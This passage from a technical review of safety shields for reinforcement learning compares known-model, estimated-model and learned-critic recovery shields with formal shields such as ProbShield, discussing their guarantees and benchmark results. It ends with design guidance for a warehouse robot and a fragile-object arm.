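Training cannot realistically meet the bound in MiniPacman, a small version of the Pacman game. With the settings used there, a horizon of 20 steps and an error of 0.0005, the bound calls for 1.6 billion visits to each of the game's 40,620 state-action pairs, before its other factors are included. This would take about 800 years at 2,600 steps per second, the speed of the fastest versions. In the listed settings, random exploration tapers off over 250,000 steps, or about six steps per pair.

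The shield also estimates each risk by simulating possible futures in the estimated model. The proof requires about 80 million simulations per check to bound the resulting error, but the listed setting is 8,124, so the guarantee does not apply to the results below.

The bound is a worst case, and real problems can need much less data. In most games, a move has only a few possible results, whereas the formula allows for a jump to any state. On the ledge, about 3,500 trials are enough to estimate the slip probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Even then, halving the error takes four times as much data, because the error is squared in the formula.

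A more cautious way to use an estimated model is to prove safety for a range of models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use confidence intervals to do this, because a shield computed from single best estimates loses its guarantee when the estimates are slightly wrong. With high confidence, their shield is safe at any point during learning, and it permits more actions as data accumulate. For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a lower bound on safety using a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Both methods recover part of the formal guarantee, but their shields are restrictive wherever data are scarce.

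### The price of learning the critic

The learned-critic version has a weaker guarantee. *RECREG* proves that the critic's decisions eventually become correct if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, but it does not bound how long this takes. *RECREG* also initializes the recovery policy's risk estimates to zero, so every action looks safe at first.

"Every pair" includes stepping off the ledge from position 1. A working shield blocks this action, which prevents the visits the proof requires. In a simulator, the designer can switch off the shield and let the robot fall as often as necessary, but a physical robot would need an endless series of accidents to meet the condition. In practice, a critic's risk estimate for a very dangerous action does not need to be exact as long as it is above the limit, but the proof gives no bound on how many accidents it takes to reach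 such an estimate.

*ProSh* offers a guarantee for a critic that is still imperfect. Its shield keeps the expected discounted cost below

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. If a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 add 2 to the budget, and the bound says nothing. Reducing the added term to 0.01 would require an error of at most 0.00005 everywhere. Accuracy on average does not help, because a single misjudged action determines Δ, and the actions a critic is most likely to misjudge are dangerous ones that rarely appear in the data.

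The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. *ProSh* reports that the cost stayed within the limit throughout training in two of six simulated tasks and after a few steps in two others. In the remaining two, where the agent had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the cost sometimes exceeded the limit. Each result comes from only three training runs.

### The measured difference

In MiniPacman, the agent has to collect one piece of food and avoid a ghost for up to 100 steps. The ghost moves randomly 60% of the time and otherwise heads for the agent. In Bridge Crossing, the agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid without slipping into lava. In Media Streaming, it has to keep a data buffer from running empty at any point in 40 steps, and receives a penalty of 1 each time it uses the fast connection.

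These are the averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs:

| Task and target safety | Source of the risk estimate | Safety probability | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | Known model | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | Estimated model | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | Learned critic | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | Known model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
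| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | Estimated model | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | Learned critic | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | Known model | 0.951 | −21.4 |
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | Estimated model | 0.985 | −22.9 |
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | Learned critic | 0.961 | −21.7 |

*RECREG* reports the known-model results separately from the others, but the targets for these three tasks are the same in both sets and match the paper's task descriptions. The learned-critic results are labeled only with the method's name, and are identified here by elimination because the other two versions have their own labels.

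In MiniPacman, the agent with the learned critic ran into the ghost in 10.6% of episodes, compared with 0.3% for the version with a known model. The learned critic still helped a great deal, since an agent trained without safety measures was caught in about 60% of episodes. But a standard method that uses an adjustable penalty for violations instead of a shield was just as safe, with a safety probability of 0.894, and earned a higher return of 0.981.

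The estimated-model version nearly reached the target but almost never collected the food, probably because the shield rejected most of the task policy's actions. An agent that gave up the task would still score well on safety, so safety and task performance have to be read together. The estimated-model version was also slow. With 10,000 simulated futures per check, the agent made about 27 decisions per second, compared with 2,600 for the other two versions.

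The gap nearly disappears in the smaller tasks, Bridge Crossing (2,000 state-action pairs) and Media Streaming (40), where the shield looks only four or five steps ahead instead of 20. *RECREG* attributes most of the missed targets to larger state spaces, where it is harder to explore and to estimate risk. In Media Streaming, the known-model version fell below its target by about one standard error, which is consistent with chance.

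A fourth comparison is harder to interpret because the task description gives the target safety probability as 0.975, while the results give it as 0.99. In a gridworld with the 22-state automaton, the safety probability was 0.997 with a known model, 0.996 with an estimated one and 0.979 with a learned critic. The learned critic therefore met only the lower target.

All of these figures come from the end of training. They leave out the early episodes, when a learned critic makes the most mistakes and a known model is already correct, so they probably understate what the designer gives up.

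*RECREG* also names Recovery RL as its closest competitor, lists the settings used for it and argues that its critic makes the shield too cautious. But the results tables contain no figures for Recovery RL, so they cannot show how much this matters.

### Two formal shields compared

A formal guarantee can also reduce reward, depending on how the shield enforces it. ProbShield gives each state a safety level, a violation budget like the one described earlier. With each action, the agent declares a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by each state's probability, may not exceed the current level. No level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

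Suppose the ledge robot is at position 2 with a level of 0.12. It moves away and declares a level of 0 for the dock and 1 for position 1. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is below 0.12, so the shield accepts. If the robot slips to position 1, its level is 1 and it may take any action there, including stepping off the ledge. The total risk is still only 0.1. With the running balance from *RECREG*, the robot would arrive at position 1 with a balance of 0.12, and the shield would block the step off the ledge.

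ProbShield makes the agent commit to a level of risk for each possible outcome, so it can permit risky behaviour that is acceptable only because the situation is rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because their shield has no information about what the agent would have done in other situations. However, an ordinary policy trained without ProbShield does not specify these levels, so a designer cannot simply put ProbShield in front of it.

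An agent may not find the best policy even when it is available. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shielded agents were safe throughout training and earned close to the highest possible reward in the gridworld tasks. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially where the shortest path was dangerous. One test used a Pacman game whose safety abstraction had more than 100,000 states even without the coins.

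*RECREG* compares its known-model version with ProbShield on four tasks:

| Task | Return, known-model recovery | Return, ProbShield | Safety, known-model recovery | Safety, ProbShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media Streaming | −21.4 | −26.0 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| Bridge Crossing | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Gridworld with 22-state automaton | 26.3 | 19.0 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| MiniPacman | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

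The simpler recovery scheme earned more reward than ProbShield in every task, although it was also less safe in Media Streaming. *RECREG* attributes the higher reward to the fact that ProbShield's agents have a much larger set of choices to learn, which grows with the number of possible next states. Two of ProbShield's three developers wrote this comparison, so a careless implementation is unlikely to be the cause. Although the recovery scheme's restriction gives up the best policy in theory, it made a good policy easier to learn in these tasks.

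### Results from camera images

For tasks with images, *RECREG* replaces the table of transition probabilities with a learned world model. At each step, the shield simulates 512 futures and switches to the recovery policy if the estimated risk exceeds 0.01. Because this limit is fixed for every step, the shield no longer guarantees a bound on the total risk over an episode. An episode of the Atari game Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the limits could add up to 270, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

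In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and rescues divers. One rule required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut the violation rate to about a seventh of the unshielded rate, and the average return was slightly higher, at 2,700 instead of 2,440. For a second rule, which covered oxygen, enemies and surfacing without a diver, the violation rate fell by only about 16%, because an agent that plays well already tends to follow this rule. The differences in return are within or close to the variation between the five training runs.

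In three Safety Gym tasks, where a simulated vehicle has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, safety cost more reward:

| Task | Return without → with shield | Violation rate without → with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 → 17.3 | 0.056 → 0.005 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 → 7.9 | 0.188 → 0.021 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 → 7.6 | 0.084 → 0.004 |

If these are rates per step, as their size suggests, the shielded agent in PointGoal1 still committed about five violations per 1,000-step episode. Approximate model-based shielding, an earlier method that also uses a world model, performed almost identically in these tasks. The theory behind *RECREG* therefore made little measurable difference once a neural network had replaced the known model.

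## Choosing between a learned shield, a formal shield and a mixture

Designers can choose a shield for each hazard separately. A formal shield can keep a robot arm inside its workspace because the arm's position follows from its joint angles, but the same arm may need a learned shield for gripping a ripe peach. Five questions mostly determine the choice. Their order matters because a "no" to an early question can make later ones irrelevant. For example, a good model of the robot doesn't help if nobody can say which of its states are unsafe.

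### Can someone write down the unsafe states?

Some harms can be written as a test that a program runs on measured quantities, such as "faster than 1 metre per second in the loading zone". For these, every design is possible, and a formal shield is worth trying first. If people recognise the harm only when they see it, they can still label recordings, which favours a learned shield. If nobody can list the harms, the remaining options are to treat as unsafe whatever the robot cannot undo or whatever its models cannot predict. Both tend to reduce task performance.

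A written rule about actions is not yet a shield. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, describe a system in which a learner proposes actions and a "guardian" replaces each forbidden one with the nearest permitted one. The title suggests a safety proof obtained from data. However, the designer supplies the rule that separates permitted from forbidden actions, and the theorem is about this update of the task values:

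new Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[max over permitted a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

Here R is the reward and γ is the discount for later rewards. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, proves that applying the update to any two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, which gives the best return available with permitted actions. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one permitted action in every state.

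The theorem does not show that the permitted actions are safe. Suppose the rule on the ledge forbids only the step off it from position 1. The theorem holds for this rule, and the robot that moves back and forth obeys the rule at every step until it falls. A formal shield would also work backward from the fall to find the moves that make it likely. In a test on the Atari game Seaquest, the guardian usefully delayed violations but did not eliminate them. Its median time to a first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

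### Is there a model worth trusting?

A formal shield is preferable when the model is trustworthy, because it works from the first step and with any task policy. One way to check the model is to replay logs from the real machine and look for transitions that the model rules out. A single such transition shows that the model is wrong, but finding none does not prove it correct, because the logs may be missing rare events. Without a full model, the choice depends on which part is missing. *RECREG* covers a range of cases, with versions that use a known model, an estimated model or a learned critic.

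**Known states, unknown probabilities.** Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed log. The designer supplies the unsafe states, the target states and a list of the possible transitions. The algorithm estimates each transition probability from the log and puts an interval around it, extending in each direction by

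√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. The algorithm then computes each action's risk with the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and permits the action if this risk is below a threshold.

The earlier ledge log has 89 "away" moves from position 2 and ten from position 1. If the robot slipped in about a tenth of each, and the 10% overall chance of error that Galesloot and colleagues accept is split across the ledge's six possible transitions, the slip probability could be as high as 0.26 at position 2 and 0.59 at position 1. In the worst case, a robot that always moves away falls with probability 0.17, although the true figure is 0.011. With a threshold of 0.12, no action at the start passes. The method then falls back on the action closest to the threshold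 and any others within a small margin of it, but its guarantee assumes that some action always passes.

With 240 "away" moves from each position, the worst-case risk drops to 0.048 and the shield permits "away". A careful robot would need about 2,200 episodes to make 240 moves from position 1, and would fall about 24 times during those episodes. Computing the shield from data therefore does not avoid violations, but it handles missing evidence better than a critic does. If none of the ten moves from position 1 had ended in a fall, a critic could rate them as safe, while the interval would still allow a slip probability of 0.49.

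The theorem states that, with high probability, every permitted action has a true risk within the threshold if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like other limits on single actions, this guarantee does not bound the total risk.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four simulated problems, the largest with 118,000 states. The shield helped most when logs were small. In a Pacman-like maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than unshielded runs as a whole, at every log size. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The evidence on safety is indirect because it comes from reward. Only unsafe states carried a negative reward, so a negative average means that an agent could reach one, but an agent with a positive average may still have reached some.

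In experiments that kept one threshold for all log sizes, the shielded version of the logged policy did worse with more data in some problems. More data narrows the intervals, which lowers the worst-case risks, so the same threshold permits more actions. A designer should therefore revisit the threshold as the log grows.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use intervals but enforce a total violation budget, so their method is the better choice when a simulator can supply samples for every state and action. They also cover the case where the possible transitions are unknown. The designer must then assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. If an action has always led to the same place and the assumed minimum is 0.01, about 370 samples rule out any other result with 95% confidence. With a minimum of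 0.001, it takes about 3,700. In their experiments, shields built from intervals met the required safety level when samples were few, while those built from single best estimates often missed it.

When position and speed vary continuously, counting transitions no longer works. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. It looks for a set of states in which the agent, starting from any of them, can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The search starts with every state that obeys the safety rule. It estimates the chance of staying inside the set from each state, subtracts a margin for error and removes the states that fall short, repeating this until the set stops changing.

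The result is only a candidate, because a search that reuses the same data many times can produce a set that looks safe by luck. The method tests the candidate once on separate data and accepts it only if every state passes. With a confidence level of 95%, an unsafe candidate passes this test at most 5% of the time. The share of accepted sets that are safe can still be lower than 95%, since if the search produced only unsafe candidates, every accepted one would be unsafe. Each later update needs fresh test data and adds another chance of error.

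The proof requires test data that are independent of the current shield and learner. On a physical robot, this could mean collecting the data without the newest shield's protection. The method also needs a small initial safe set and actions that keep the robot inside it.

Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. With each of two learning algorithms, runs without a violation rose from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell to 20 with the other. These runs do not test the theorem closely, because the experiment used a tuned error margin. The problem is also tiny, with two state variables that need a grid of 6,000 points. Six joints at the same resolution would need about 5 × 10²² points.

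**No usable list of states.** For a camera or a video game, the designer can learn a world model and simulate ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need only a label for each visited state. Before each action, their shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 futures in the learned model, each starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy for 15 steps.
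2. It adds a safety critic's estimate at the end of each, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps without more simulation.
3. It permits the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may contain a violation. Otherwise a backup policy acts.

The target is a 90% chance of staying safe, and requiring 99% instead leaves room for an estimation error of 0.09. For this margin to be enough over 30 steps, the learned model must meet the same kind of accuracy requirement as in *RECREG*, here an error of at most 0.003 in each one-step prediction. Even then, the formula gives only about 75% confidence for one check with 512 simulations, and it does not cover errors in the critic. Nobody can verify such accuracy for a model learned from Atari images, so the theorem is more useful for choosing settings than as a guarantee.

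In five Atari games, the shielded agent had fewer violations during training than the same agent without a shield. The reduction ranged from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. Each figure comes from a single run. In Enduro, a different algorithm with no safety measures had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent's 132,147.

### How many violations can the project afford?

If the project cannot allow any real violations, a critic has none to learn from, which favours a formal shield or training in a simulator. PROCO's imagined violations can partly replace real ones, but they require a written constraint. If the project can stage several hundred failures, as in most of the Recovery RL tasks, a learned shield becomes practical.

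The designer must also budget for failures after training begins. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training, because it learns every component from scratch. Even the shielded agent committed at least 10,936 violations in each game, which is acceptable only in simulation. For physical equipment, the designer should train the critic and recovery policy beforehand.

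### Is there a reliable fallback?

A formal shield that forbids all risk always leaves a permitted action as long as the robot starts in the winning region. A learned shield needs a separate fallback. If engineers already have a good one, such as braking, they should use it instead of a learned recovery policy. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their framework accepts a ready-made backup policy. The critic then only has to predict when braking will still work, and engineers can test its predictions by braking from many recorded states.

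If no fallback works reliably, a better critic will not help much. A formal shield can keep the robot away from states it cannot escape, provided a model exists. Without a model, the designer should change the task, for example by lowering the speed or the load until stopping is safe.

### What failure rate must the designer show?

Under the 3/n rule, showing that a learned shield's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 episodes without a failure, which is feasible for many robots. A limit of 1 in a million would take 3 million such episodes, or nearly six years at one minute each. Testing a learned shield on real equipment is therefore realistic when the failure limit is moderate, while a very low limit favours a formal shield.

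A formal shield's guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. Suppose a shield computed from data has a guaranteed violation rate below 1 in a million, with 95% confidence. There may still be a 5% chance that the model's confidence intervals missed the true probabilities, in which case the guarantee does not apply. To support a very low rate, the designer needs similarly strong evidence for the model, which usually comes from physics or mechanical limits rather than logged data.

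### Layering the two shields

In a layered design, a small formal shield covers the hazards that someone can specify, and a learned shield covers the rest. The task policy proposes an action, and the critic scores its risk. If the score is too high, the recovery policy supplies another action. The formal shield then checks the chosen action, whichever policy it came from, and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

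In a mixture, the formal shield should come last because its proof holds for any policy that feeds into it, even a badly trained recovery policy, but doesn't cover changes made to the action afterwards. If the critic came last, a recovery action could break a rule that the formal shield had just enforced. The formal shield still has to either forbid all risk or limit the total risk.

In a mixture, if only the critic rates an action as too risky, the recovery policy chooses a replacement, which must also satisfy the formal rules. If only the formal shield forbids the action, the shield blocks it however low the critic's risk score is. If the shield forbids the recovery policy's replacement, it should use the critic to pick the least risky permitted action. A simpler design gives the recovery policy the list of permitted actions in advance. Either way, the designer should train the critic with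 the formal shield running, because otherwise the critic's predictions will describe a different system.

The case for letting the formal shield override the critic depends on what the proof covers, and the override can cause harm when the formal model leaves out a hazard. For example, an emergency stop that prevents a collision can tip over a tall load, even if the critic correctly rated the stop as dangerous. Designers should count such conflicts when testing their particular system, since only those tests can show how often they occur. If conflicts are frequent, the specification probably needs another rule, such as a limit on braking force with a tall load.

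### A warehouse robot and a fragile-object arm

Suppose one team is building a warehouse robot with a known map and speed limits, and another is building an arm that handles fragile objects using camera images. Their answers might look like this:

| Question | Warehouse robot | Fragile-object arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can someone write down the unsafe states? | Yes for shelves and speed limits, partly for people | Not for damage, but yes for the arm's own position and speed |
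| Is there a trustworthy model? | A map and measured braking distances | Only for the arm itself |
| How many violations are affordable? | None involving people | Hundreds, using cheap copies |
| Is there a reliable fallback? | Braking | Only for some grips |
| What failure rate must the team show? | Very low for injuries | 1 broken object in 1,000 |

For the warehouse robot, the answers favour a formal shield as the main protection. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at b metres per second squared. From speed v, it needs

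0.2·v + v²/(2b)

metres to stop. With b = 1, the shield can allow up to 1.2 metres per second at one metre from a shelf. On a wet floor where b is only 0.5, the robot would need nearly 1.7 metres to stop from that speed and would hit the shelf. A conservative model therefore uses the wet-floor value, which lowers the limit to 0.9. A map of 50 by 40 metres with 10-centimetre cells, eight headings and ten speeds has 16 million states. That is too many for a tool that handles only small models, but far below the billions that other formal shields have covered.

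Safety around people is harder to specify, because a shelf can hide someone. If the model assumes that a person may appear half a metre ahead at any corner, the robot has to slow to 0.6 metres per second there, and even further if the person is walking toward it. A team that can accept the delay does not need a learned shield. Otherwise, it can allow more speed at corners and add a critic, trained on near misses, that slows the robot when someone seems likely to step out. The formal speed limit then still prevents collisions with shelves but no longer with every hidden person, so the injury rate depends partly on the critic, and the team has to test the critic. Conflicts between the layers should be rare, because the critic can only lower the speed.

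The arm has to rely mostly on a learned shield, because a camera can show that a glass has broken, but no simple condition on positions can predict when one is about to slip. The team can stage several hundred failures with cheap glasses, varying the grip, weight and lighting, and have operators demonstrate how to lower a slipping object. Holding still is not a safe default, because the glass may keep sliding. A touch sensor is probably worth adding if the camera cannot show how firm the grip is. The final test requires at least 3,000 handlings with no broken glass, which takes about 50 hours at one minute each, and the team has to repeat it after retraining the task policy.

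The arm still benefits from a small formal layer that limits its speed and keeps it out of the area where people stand. If a glass slips, the recovery policy may output a fast lunge to catch it. The formal shield should block the lunge and let the glass fall, because the speed limit protects people.

If the objects were irreplaceable, such as museum pieces, the team could not risk breaking any. Cheap copies might not slip or crack in the same way, so 3,000 test handlings of copies would be weak evidence about the real objects. The team could not show that any shield described here had a low failure rate under those conditions, so a person should keep control of the arm.
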